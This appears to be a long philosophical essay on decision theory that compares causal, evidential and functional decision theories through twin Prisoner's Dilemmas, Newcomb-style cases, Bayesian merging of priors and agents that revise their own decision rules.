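Three choices with two options each give eight combinations. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates what a physical agent would bring about, given its current beliefs. Functional decision theory instead evaluates what a computation would bring about, given its earlier beliefs. Timeless decision theory differs from CDT only in treating the agent as a computation.

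The twins learn nothing during the game, so it doesn't matter which beliefs they use. FDT and CDT differ here only because they are based on different views of the agent, which determine whether the other player's move is a state of the world or part of the choice. Kollin concludes that the two theories address different decision problems, so we can't say that one did better than the other at the same task. He compares the theories to two utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters but disagree about which beings are conscious. The utilitarians will often recommend different acts, but we learn nothing from this about the ethical theory they share.

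He thinks that FDT's success against EDT in the smoking lesion case may have a similar explanation. Suppose an evidential theorist regards herself as a computation and smokes because her decision theory tells her to. The statistics describe people who smoked for other reasons, so her smoking is not evidence that she has the lesion. An evidential theory that treats the agent as a program can therefore permit smoking too.

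A defender of FDT could accept all this and say that the results are a reason to prefer the program view. Kollin answers with a parody, genetic decision theory, which counts everyone with the same genes as one agent. Under this theory, identical twins in separate rooms are a single agent, which can get 3 for each twin by cooperating or 1 for each by defecting, so it should cooperate. Twins who both follow the theory do better than twins who both follow CDT, but nobody would conclude from this that an agent is a set of genes.

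One reader replied that the genetic view is false because identical twins sometimes make different choices. A player who treats her twin as herself expects to get 3 by cooperating. But if the twins' choices match only 60% of the time, her expected payoff is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from cooperating and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 from defecting. Another reader imagined a game between people with the same genes and different decision theories, in which the player who holds the genetic view cooperates and the other exploits her. If this reply is right, we can test a view of the agent, and poor results can help show that it is false.

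Kollin agrees that the genetic view is false, which is why he chose it for a parody. He thinks we should reject it because its predictions are false, not because of what its followers earn. When both twins happen to follow the theory, they earn as much as they would with FDT, but this doesn't make the theory a better account of what an agent is. He thinks we should argue directly about which view describes agency more accurately or usefully. For example, a purely physical description might be too detailed to capture what we mean by an agent, while a description in terms of computation raises hard questions about uncertainty over logical facts.

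He has some sympathy for people who are more confident that copies should cooperate than they are in any explanation of why. For them, a view of the agent might gain support by providing such an explanation. But Yudkowsky and Soares defend cooperation on the grounds that it earns more money. And if the requirement is that identical agents should regard themselves as determining each other's choices, we can check which views meet it without adding up anyone's winnings.

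### What accuracy can settle

Accuracy counts against the genetic view, and against a player who mistakes a stranger for a copy. It is harder to use against a causal theorist who knows that her opponent is an exact copy. She correctly predicts that both players will defect and get 1 each. She can grant that their outputs always match and still deny that both are hers. Kollin makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem, where a causal theorist may know that the predictor contains a copy of her but ignore the copy because she has no causal influence on it.

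*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) traces the disagreement to the causal model. In a physical model, one twin's decision rule is not an effect of the other's, so changing one leaves the other unchanged. FDT cooperates only if we treat the twin's rule as a logical consequence of the player's own. Watching the twins won't tell us which model to use, because their moves match in both.

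Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT goes wrong even when its followers have accurate beliefs. Suppose a perfect predictor leaves the opaque box empty and a CDT agent takes both boxes. She would say that if she had taken only the opaque box, she would have left with nothing, but that could happen only if the perfect predictor had made a mistake.

They think this kind of reasoning does badly in a case called Death in Damascus. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will die tomorrow if the two of them are in the same city. Death has already predicted which city the man will be in and will go there. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to the man, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. He can also pay $1 to let a truly random coin choose the city, which gives him a 50% chance of escaping. If he follows CDT, he treats Death's location as independent of his own choice, so one of the cities always seems to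 offer at least a 50% chance of survival. He declines the coin, even though he believes he will certainly die without it.

This result is embarrassing for CDT, but it isn't clearly about the agent. EDT treats the man as one person in one place and still recommends buying the coin. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) suggests a way for CDT to recommend it too. If CDT leaves the man undecided between the cities, he needs a way to break the tie. His real options may then be a method that Death can predict and a coin that Death can't. Described this way, the coin gives him a better chance of survival, and CDT tells him to pay for it.

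A critic might also accuse FDT's followers of wrongly believing that they can control mathematical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT has the same difficulty in a deterministic world, where only one physical act is possible but the agent imagines doing others. They conclude that worries about control can't favour either theory. If they are right, these worries leave open whether the program view is correct.

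### The lack of a neutral measure

The argument from success also faces the objection that we must choose whose winnings to count before we can compare them, which *You're Not One "You"* raises about the coin toss. The essay calls the argument circular for this reason, and says that a defender of EDT who counts only the person who has seen tails also argues in a circle.

The objection is weaker in the twins' game, because the cooperators have more money than the defectors whether we count by body or by program. The dispute is about what to compare the cooperators' payoff of 3 with. A program-based theorist compares it with the 1 each player gets when both defect, while a causal theorist compares it with the 5 a cooperator would have got by defecting against the same opponent.

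Caspar Oesterheld argues more generally that there is no agreed measure of which decision theory does better, even in a single problem. He suspects that choosing a measure is about as hard as choosing a theory, because plausible measures correspond closely to plausible theories. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* illustrates this with eight possible meanings of "better". Suppose a miracle changes someone's choice in Newcomb's problem at the last moment. The prediction stays the same, so taking both boxes does better, as CDT implies. If we instead compare people who actually take one box with people who take two, the first group does better, as EDT implies. If the miracle happens earlier, when the agent acquires its program, the predictor can take the change into account, and taking one box again does better.

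A commenter on that essay compared decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry. People then might have thought there was no best way to classify materials, until chemists found a far more useful one. Another commenter replied that the comparison works if decision theory is for building useful agents or making good predictions, but that many disputes seem to be about what is rational apart from any such purpose.

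Someone also suggested settling the matter with a tournament like those Robert Axelrod ran for strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The winner would depend on how often each problem came up. Suppose a player who pays after tails gains an average of 0.5 from each coin toss, but loses 10 each time she follows FDT in Schwarz's dilemma about having children. She does better than someone who refuses in both cases only if she faces more than 20 coin tosses for each such dilemma.

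Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes judging a theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker could get a whole population to follow it. In Newcomb's problem, this depends on how much the theory affects the prediction. Let Δ be the increase in the chance that the predictor expects someone to take both boxes if the population follows CDT instead of EDT. With the usual amounts, CDT followers gain $1,000 each from the transparent box and lose an average of Δ × $1,000,000 from the opaque one, so CDT does better if Δ is below 0.1%. If the predictor uses only facts that the theory doesn't affect, such as age, Δ is zero and CDT does better. If the theory completely determines the prediction, EDT does better.

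Sjölander acknowledges that the right measure depends on the perspective we adopt, and the policy-maker's perspective is reasonable. But the model already treats each member of the population as a separate agent. In the twins' game, the measure would also be a poor way to test views of the agent. A policy-maker could get 3 for every player by teaching FDT, genetic decision theory to identical twins, or the rule "always cooperate". All three get the same score because they produce the same moves, whatever the players believe about who they are.

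### Evaluating acts, agents and procedures

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that Yudkowsky and Soares use "gets the most utility" in several senses. They sometimes mean the winnings of agents who follow a theory, sometimes the average result of repeating a dilemma, and sometimes results in possible situations the agent isn't in. He also separates the standard that makes something right from the procedure people should use to meet it. In chess, the standard for winning is checkmate, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early.

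CDT is usually a standard for judging acts. The claim that FDT's followers end up richer is about a procedure, so it doesn't directly contradict CDT. The best procedure also depends on the world. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, a parent should hope their child followed a different procedure. Since no human brain could do the calculations that any of these theories requires at every moment, the most successful procedure for a person will be a collection of simpler rules.

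The same distinction applies to views of the agent. Thinking of yourself as a program might bring better results even if that view is incorrect, just as a tired swimmer might do better by believing that the shore is close. MacAskill recommends using CDT to evaluate acts and kinds of people separately. It may be right to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma and still be best to be the kind of person who cooperates, for example because others can tell what kind of person you are.

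He also describes a case in which following FDT has a terrible result. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill you, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor. Under FDT, you should take the left box, because if your procedure led to that choice, the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there.

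Demski replied in the comments that we should judge a policy by the probabilities stated in the case. People who would take the left box almost always live and keep their $100, while people who would take the right box always pay it. He calls a policy optimal if it has the highest expected utility given what the agent believed before observing anything. This defines "does better" exactly, but MacAskill denies that the definition is right for someone who can already see the bomb.

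In the later essay *coherent care*, Demski resists the idea that CDT and updateless theories simply answer different questions. He defines a decision problem as something we can put a decision procedure into to see what happens, not just as an agent's beliefs and options at one moment. We can then ask how well a procedure performs on average in each problem. He also thinks an agent is typically a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice shouldn't set those decisions against one another.

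This is a reason not to judge each of a person's decisions in isolation. It gives less support to treating selfish twins as one agent, because each twin wants money only for herself. Demski also acknowledges that updateless theory needs a prior that the decision problem doesn't supply. And to put a procedure into the twins' game, we must already know whether to put it into one room or both.

### Greene's defence of judging by results

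Greene thinks success should come first in decision theory. If we remove differences in people's goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, it seems odd that the most rational people would still do worse than others. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist who tests what a drug does, and proposes testing theories with imaginary experiments.

An experiment of this kind changes one thing and observes the effect. In Newcomb's problem, we can change the act while holding the prediction fixed. Taking both boxes then earns $1,000 more than taking one. Or, before the prediction is made, we can change which theory the agent follows. An agent whose theory recommends taking one box then usually earns $1,000,000, and an agent whose theory recommends taking both usually earns $1,000. Greene therefore sees the dispute as about what to vary, and both experiments measure ordinary causal effects.

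To keep the test fair, he requires that the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate, and that rewards not depend directly on which theory they follow. In the smoking lesion case, changing a person's theory has no effect on the lesion, so people who follow a theory that rules out smoking lose the pleasure without gaining any protection. With these conditions, he answers the objection that judging theories by their results lets anyone make a chosen theory win by inventing a strange enough case.

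However, Greene's approach doesn't require the program view. He discusses David Gauthier's proposal that people should carry out a plan if adopting it earlier would have maximised their expected utility. An ordinary person could take one box for this reason, without supposing that she is also present in the predictor's simulation. Greene finds faults in Gauthier's proposal and several similar ones, but these proposals show that a theory can be designed for the same success without changing what counts as the agent.

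Greene's experiments also have a limit. If a predictor made the prediction before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can affect it. Greene says that an experiment on such a case tests whatever produced the agent, not the agent's own rationality. Timing matters for the twins in the same way. If a player adopts a theory before the copying, the theory affects both copies, and a cooperative one earns each of them 3 instead of 1. If the copies already exist and each adopts a theory separately, changing one copy's theory doesn't change the other's move, so a causal experiment on that copy favours defection. FDT recommends cooperation in both cases, but Greene's method supports that advice only when the theory is adopted before the copying.

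### A theory that would choose itself

Defenders of FDT have another answer to the charge that every theory wins by its own measure. They point out that CDT and EDT, by their own measures, would often recommend following FDT on later problems, while FDT would recommend continuing to follow FDT. This argument doesn't need a neutral measure, because it depends only on whether each theory recommends its own continued use.

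Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with a case of blackmail. A blackmailer can start a computer program that will publish a secret and cost the victim $1,000,000 unless the victim pays her $1,000. She is a perfect predictor and starts the program only if she expects payment. People who follow CDT or EDT would pay, so she blackmails them. Beforehand, they would spend money to make themselves unable to pay. People who follow FDT would refuse to pay, so she never threatens them and they don't need to make themselves unable to pay.

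This is the strongest evidence against CDT in the argument from success, because a causal theorist can't dismiss it as relying on a rival theory's standard of success. It doesn't show, however, that she would adopt all of FDT. Suppose she will be copied tonight, and the copies will play the twins' game tomorrow. If she cares about their payoffs, she should adopt a rule that makes both cooperate. But if she was copied yesterday, a rule she adopts today affects only her own move, and CDT recommends a rule of defecting. She would therefore choose a rule of cooperating with future copies but not with existing ones.

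A false view of the agent can also pass the test. A genetic theorist who is sure that identical twins always choose alike will expect her theory to earn 3 in every such game, so she will see no reason to replace it. She needs to discover that twins sometimes choose differently, and she can't learn this by endorsing her own theory.

Someone can also want a different rule without changing her view of who will follow it. The causal theorist who expects to be copied tonight can regard tomorrow's two players as separate people and still see that they will get 3 each if she gives them a cooperative rule, and 1 each if she leaves them with her own.

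## Taking the agent as given, and revising it from within

The causal theorist who gives her future copies a cooperative rule already has a view of what counts as the agent, since she counts tomorrow's players as two people. Several participants in Hanson's thread thought nobody has to defend such a view before using it. They treated it as an exogenous input, like a Bayesian's prior probabilities.

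Bayesian theory has no agreed rule for picking a first prior, but anyone who asks about this already has opinions, and the theory can start from those. One commenter argued that a person likewise already divides at least some part of herself into program and data. That part can use a program-based theory right away to decide how to divide the rest of her, and even to reconsider the division it began with. Another commenter added that an agent with a different starting division would have been a different agent, so it is unsurprising that it might have chosen differently.

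It is less clear that people have such a starting point. One participant in the thread called himself "all program", because even the light entering his eyes can make him flinch or change how he sees the world. He moved the line between program and data to suit his purpose. Someone who does this has several views to start from, and in the twins' game those views may lead to opposite choices.

Another complaint was that appealing to a "prior" lets people stop asking questions too early. In game theory, a Bayesian could say that each player should do what is best given her prior about the other player. In Hi-Lo, this means choosing High if she thinks there is more than a one-third chance that the other player will choose it. The advice is correct, but a theorist who stopped there would never have discovered Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no player gains by changing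 only her own choice.

The commenter who made the comparison with priors agreed that the origin of priors is worth investigating, and claimed only that people can use the theory in the meantime. This seems reasonable as long as they remember that part of the explanation is missing. Yudkowsky wrote in the thread that he and a colleague call the unexplained parts of their own work "magic", as a reminder that they don't understand those parts.

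### The designer's answer

Another version of this view is the suggestion that a designer will already have divided the agent into program and data. The finished agent can then take that division as given. The commenter who suggested this thought it also applies to people, insofar as they help design themselves.

As noted above, two engineers could build identical machines, and one could call a table "code" while the other calls the same table "settings". The working parts of a machine may also differ from the ones its designer had in mind. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an experiment in which a search program was supposed to evolve an oscillating circuit. Instead, it turned the tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio that amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. A designer who drew the machine's boundary around the intended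 circuit would have left out much of what produced the result.

An agent may also change after its designer has finished. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski argues that designers of highly capable AI systems must ask both which properties an agent starts with and which it will keep once it can modify itself.

The designer's answer gives the agent a starting point, but the designer still has to choose a division. If one engineer owns both machines in the twins' game and collects both payoffs, she has a good reason to build in a view that makes them cooperate. But her reason comes from her own interests, and a selfish machine in one of the rooms need not share it.

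### How evidence brings priors together

Bayesians can also defend priors by pointing out that evidence tends to reduce the differences between them. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 75% of the time. Ann thinks there is a 10% chance that it is biased, and Ben thinks there is a 90% chance. They watch 40 tosses, and 30 land heads. This result is about 187 times more likely if the coin is biased than if it is fair, so Ann's probability rises to about 95% and Ben's to more than 99.9%.

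David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about this in 1962. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, state it for two people with probability functions P and Q. Both people receive the same growing stream of evidence, which eventually settles every question they have opinions about. If P gives probability zero to everything that Q does, then the person with P is certain, in the sense of giving it probability 1, that their opinions will merge:

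d(Pₙ, Qₙ) → 0 as n → ∞

Pₙ and Qₙ are two people's probabilities after n stages of learning, and d is the largest difference between Pₙ and Qₙ for any event. If their initial probabilities, P and Q, are zero for exactly the same events, both people expect their probabilities to merge.

The theorem covers only what happens in the long run. A single piece of shared evidence can push people's opinions apart, as in this example, adapted from a case that Nielsen and Stewart discuss. A fair coin decides whether the left machine cooperates. One observer thinks the right machine is 10% likely to cooperate, and another thinks it is 90% likely. Both therefore think there is a 50% chance that the machines will make the same move. If they learn that the left machine cooperates, the first observer's probability of a match drops to 10% and the second's rises to 90%.

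The condition about zero probabilities is also demanding. Nielsen and Stewart argue that it assumes a lot of initial agreement and that rationality doesn't require it. Without it, a person who shares her evidence with someone else must give some probability to their never agreeing. Miller and Sanchirico, in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, find that if two people's priors are drawn at random, in any of a broad range of ways, there is no chance that the two will come to agree even about the next observation. Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, studies merging between people with limited computing power, but those people already agree about which streams of data count as random. So these theorems show how people who agree about what is possible can come to agree about what is likely, but not that they can do so from any starting point.

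### Whether evidence can do the same for views of the agent

Some views of the agent include predictions, which evidence can correct. A player who believes that identical twins always choose alike will give up that belief after seeing enough pairs choose differently.

The body view and the program view need not differ in this way, because exact copies make the same move on either view. If an onlooker is 90% confident that the body view is right, she will still be 90% confident after watching a thousand matches. The merging theorem doesn't apply here, because it covers only questions that the evidence eventually settles.

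In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) give evidence a larger role. An ordinary Bayesian learner has hypotheses about its surroundings and treats its own actions as coming from outside them. Their learner has hypotheses about whole "universes" that include the learner, so it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Its actions can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

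For example, suppose such a learner thinks there is a 20% chance that the other player runs the same routine and always gives the same answers. Otherwise, their answers match half the time. The chance of a match is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, so cooperating in the twins' game is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6. Before the game, the players answer two practice questions and see that their answers match both times. The chance that they share a routine rises to 50%, and the chance of a match in the game rises to 75%. Cooperating is now worth 2.25 and defecting 2, so the learner cooperates.

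The learner has found out how similar the players are, but it cooperates on that basis only because Meulemans and colleagues have it choose by EDT. A causal theorist could see the same answers, arrive at the same 75%, and defect. The model also takes as given which events are the learner's actions and which are its observations, so the learner's boundary is still an input.

Meulemans and colleagues prove a convergence theorem that requires a "grain of truth", meaning that each learner's prior must give some probability to the universe it is actually in. This is hard to guarantee when learners predict one another. Adding the first learner's best strategy to the second learner's hypotheses may change the second learner's best strategy, which may then be missing from the first learner's hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues construct a prior that avoids this problem and still covers every universe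 a computer could simulate. It gives more weight to simpler universes, and so favours universes that contain similar agents, because two agents that share a program take less space to describe.

Even so, the theorem guarantees only that each learner will come close to doing what is best by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are linked to other agents' choices. Those beliefs may be false unless further conditions hold. For example, two copies might always defect, each believing that the other would defect whatever it did. Every round turns out as they predict, and since neither ever cooperates, neither finds out whether the other would cooperate too. Where they start can therefore have a permanent effect, even though there is a fact about how alike they are.

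### The regress argument

If observation can't settle the matter, perhaps a norm of rationality can. A short argument suggests that this is impossible:

1. A norm tells an agent what to do or believe.
2. To apply a norm to herself, an agent needs a view of what she is.
3. Someone who chooses a view of the agent because a norm recommends it is applying that norm to herself.
4. She must therefore already have a view of what she is.
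5. So no norm can justify the view she started with.

The second premise is too strong. A child can follow the rule "look before you cross" without any view of what a person is. But she does have to treat crossing as hers to decide, and this weaker premise is enough for the argument to continue. Korsgaard says something close to this about acting in general.

The weak step is from 4 to 5. People need a language to write a grammar, but they can use that language to discover that their first grammar was wrong. Similarly, the rule "believe what the evidence supports" requires the player who identifies with her genes to stop believing that identical twins always choose alike. It would require the same if she were a body or a program, so her starting view doesn't affect the result.

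Other norms do depend on the starting view. "Get the highest payoff you can" leads to defection if "you" means the player in the left room and to cooperation if it means the routine running in both rooms. We can't use this norm to choose between the two views, because we have to pick one before we can apply the norm.

The regress argument therefore shows that a view of the agent can't be justified without starting assumptions. The same is true of priors, yet few people conclude that all priors are equally good. A person can still improve her view by standards she already accepts. The value of doing so depends on whether people who start with other views would reach the same one, and one way to find out is to follow an agent through such a change.

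### Adopting the program view before meeting a copy

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case with four stages. An agent can change how it makes decisions, someone copies it, each copy can change how it makes decisions, and then the copies play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the agent is Nora, who follows CDT, thinks of herself as a body and wants money only for herself. The payoffs are the usual ones, and the stages run from Monday to Thursday.

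If Nora adopts the program view on Monday, her copy inherits it, so she gets 3 instead of 1. CDT therefore recommends the change as long as she loses less than 2 by making it.

This assumes that the copy will have the new view. Suppose the technicians may have scanned her last week. If they did, the copy will follow CDT and defect. If the chance that they haven't scanned her yet is r, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth 1. She therefore gains by changing to a cooperative rule only if r is above a third. If r is 50%, cooperating is worth 1.5, so she should be willing to give up as much as 0.5 to make the change.

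Nora could do even better with a rule that treats the two players differently. Suppose she will stay in her own body and the copy will wear a red wristband. The rule "cooperate if you are wearing a red wristband, and otherwise defect" would earn her 5 and the copy nothing. By her present standard, that is better than the 3 she would get from the program view. But if the technicians will destroy her body and make two new ones, and she thinks she is equally likely to wake up in either, the wristband rule is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. So whether she should adopt the program view depends partly on which later person she expects to be.

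If Nora does nothing on Monday, it is too late by Wednesday. Under CDT, neither copy then changes its view, though each can be sure that if it did, the other would too.

In Nora's case, the person who makes the change also gets the money. *Two Types of Updatelessness* contrasts cases like this with ones where the gain goes to other possible selves, whom the agent no longer believes in when she chooses. The earlier coin toss is of the second kind, because someone who pays after tails gets nothing in return.

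An agent may also be able to change part of its program without replacing its whole view. *notes on can you control the past* distinguishes a person from her decision algorithm, a much smaller part of her that may also be running elsewhere. She can choose whether details such as the wind on her face influence a decision. The mail and weather machines could do the same with their memories. When there was a 40% chance that their memories would lead them to different moves, each did better by defecting. If their shared routine can also decide whether to consult memory, a program-based theory recommends leaving memory out, and then both cooperate and get 3. The machines would then be using the theory to decide how to divide the rest of themselves, as the commenter in Hanson's thread suggested, but they must already regard the shared routine as the thing that decides.

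### Whether different starting points lead to the same view

Nora's standard on Monday favours only a version of the program view that has a date attached, which people call "Son of CDT". Arbital's online reference entry *Son of CDT* explains that this successor takes account of logical connections only if its own creation caused them. If a predictor examines the successor, it takes one box. If the predictor examined the original CDT agent and worked out what successor it would write, the successor takes both. Any agents that the successor creates will use the same date.

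We can compare Nora with someone who has held the program view all along, and with someone who starts out like Nora but makes the change on Friday. The table shows what each of them gets in a game against an exact copy, depending on when the copying took place:

| | Copied on Sunday | Copied on Wednesday | Copied on Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program view from the start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Body view, changed on Monday | 1 | 3 | 3 |
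| Body view, changed on Friday | 1 | 1 | 3 |

All three treat Saturday's copies alike, but they never reach the same view. Even the two who started with the same view end up with different ones, because they changed on different days. None of them is wrong about what any copy will do, so further evidence won't make them agree.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives an example in which the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, so CDT recommends taking both boxes at every later point in the agent's life.

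Soares and Fallenstein show that this can be expensive. In one of their cases, a researcher has a copy of an AI system's original code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if they can see from the code that the system would pay. The system can still bind itself to refuse, and the researcher could predict this from the code. But under CDT, the system regards the researcher's prediction as independent of what it does now, and if the threat comes anyway, paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. If the system is sure the threat will come, it would even spend up to $49 million to avoid being bound.

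A player who starts with EDT will cooperate with an exact copy no matter when the copy was made, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that EDT is unstable too. In another of their cases, an investor faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost her $150 million. A perfect predictor who knows whether the scandal will happen asks her for $100 million only if there is no scandal and she would pay, or if there is a scandal and she would refuse. Once she is asked, paying would mean that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying. Before any request, she expects to lose about $100.2 million if she would pay and $0.6 million if she would refuse, so EDT recommends binding herself to refuse. The rule she ends up with therefore depends on whether she revises it before or after the request.

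The commenter dxu compares the causal theorist's position to having a bad prior, one too poor "for even self-modification to save it". The comparison is helpful, but Nora's probabilities aren't at fault. A Bayesian who gives a hypothesis probability zero can't learn that it is true, whereas Nora already knows that Sunday's copy will match her and just doesn't count this as a reason to cooperate. In this respect, a view of the agent is more like a basic desire than a prior, because people can agree about all the facts and still want different things.

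Someone might reply, I think correctly, that if we trust Nora's decisions, we should also trust her choice of successor, and if we don't, our complaint is about her original standard and not the revision. Nora's standard justifies her change, just as the program-based player's standard justifies refusing to change. But a designer has to choose which standard a system starts with. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that self-modifying systems starting with CDT or EDT would not by default arrive at a satisfactory way of making decisions, so designers can't leave this choice to the system.
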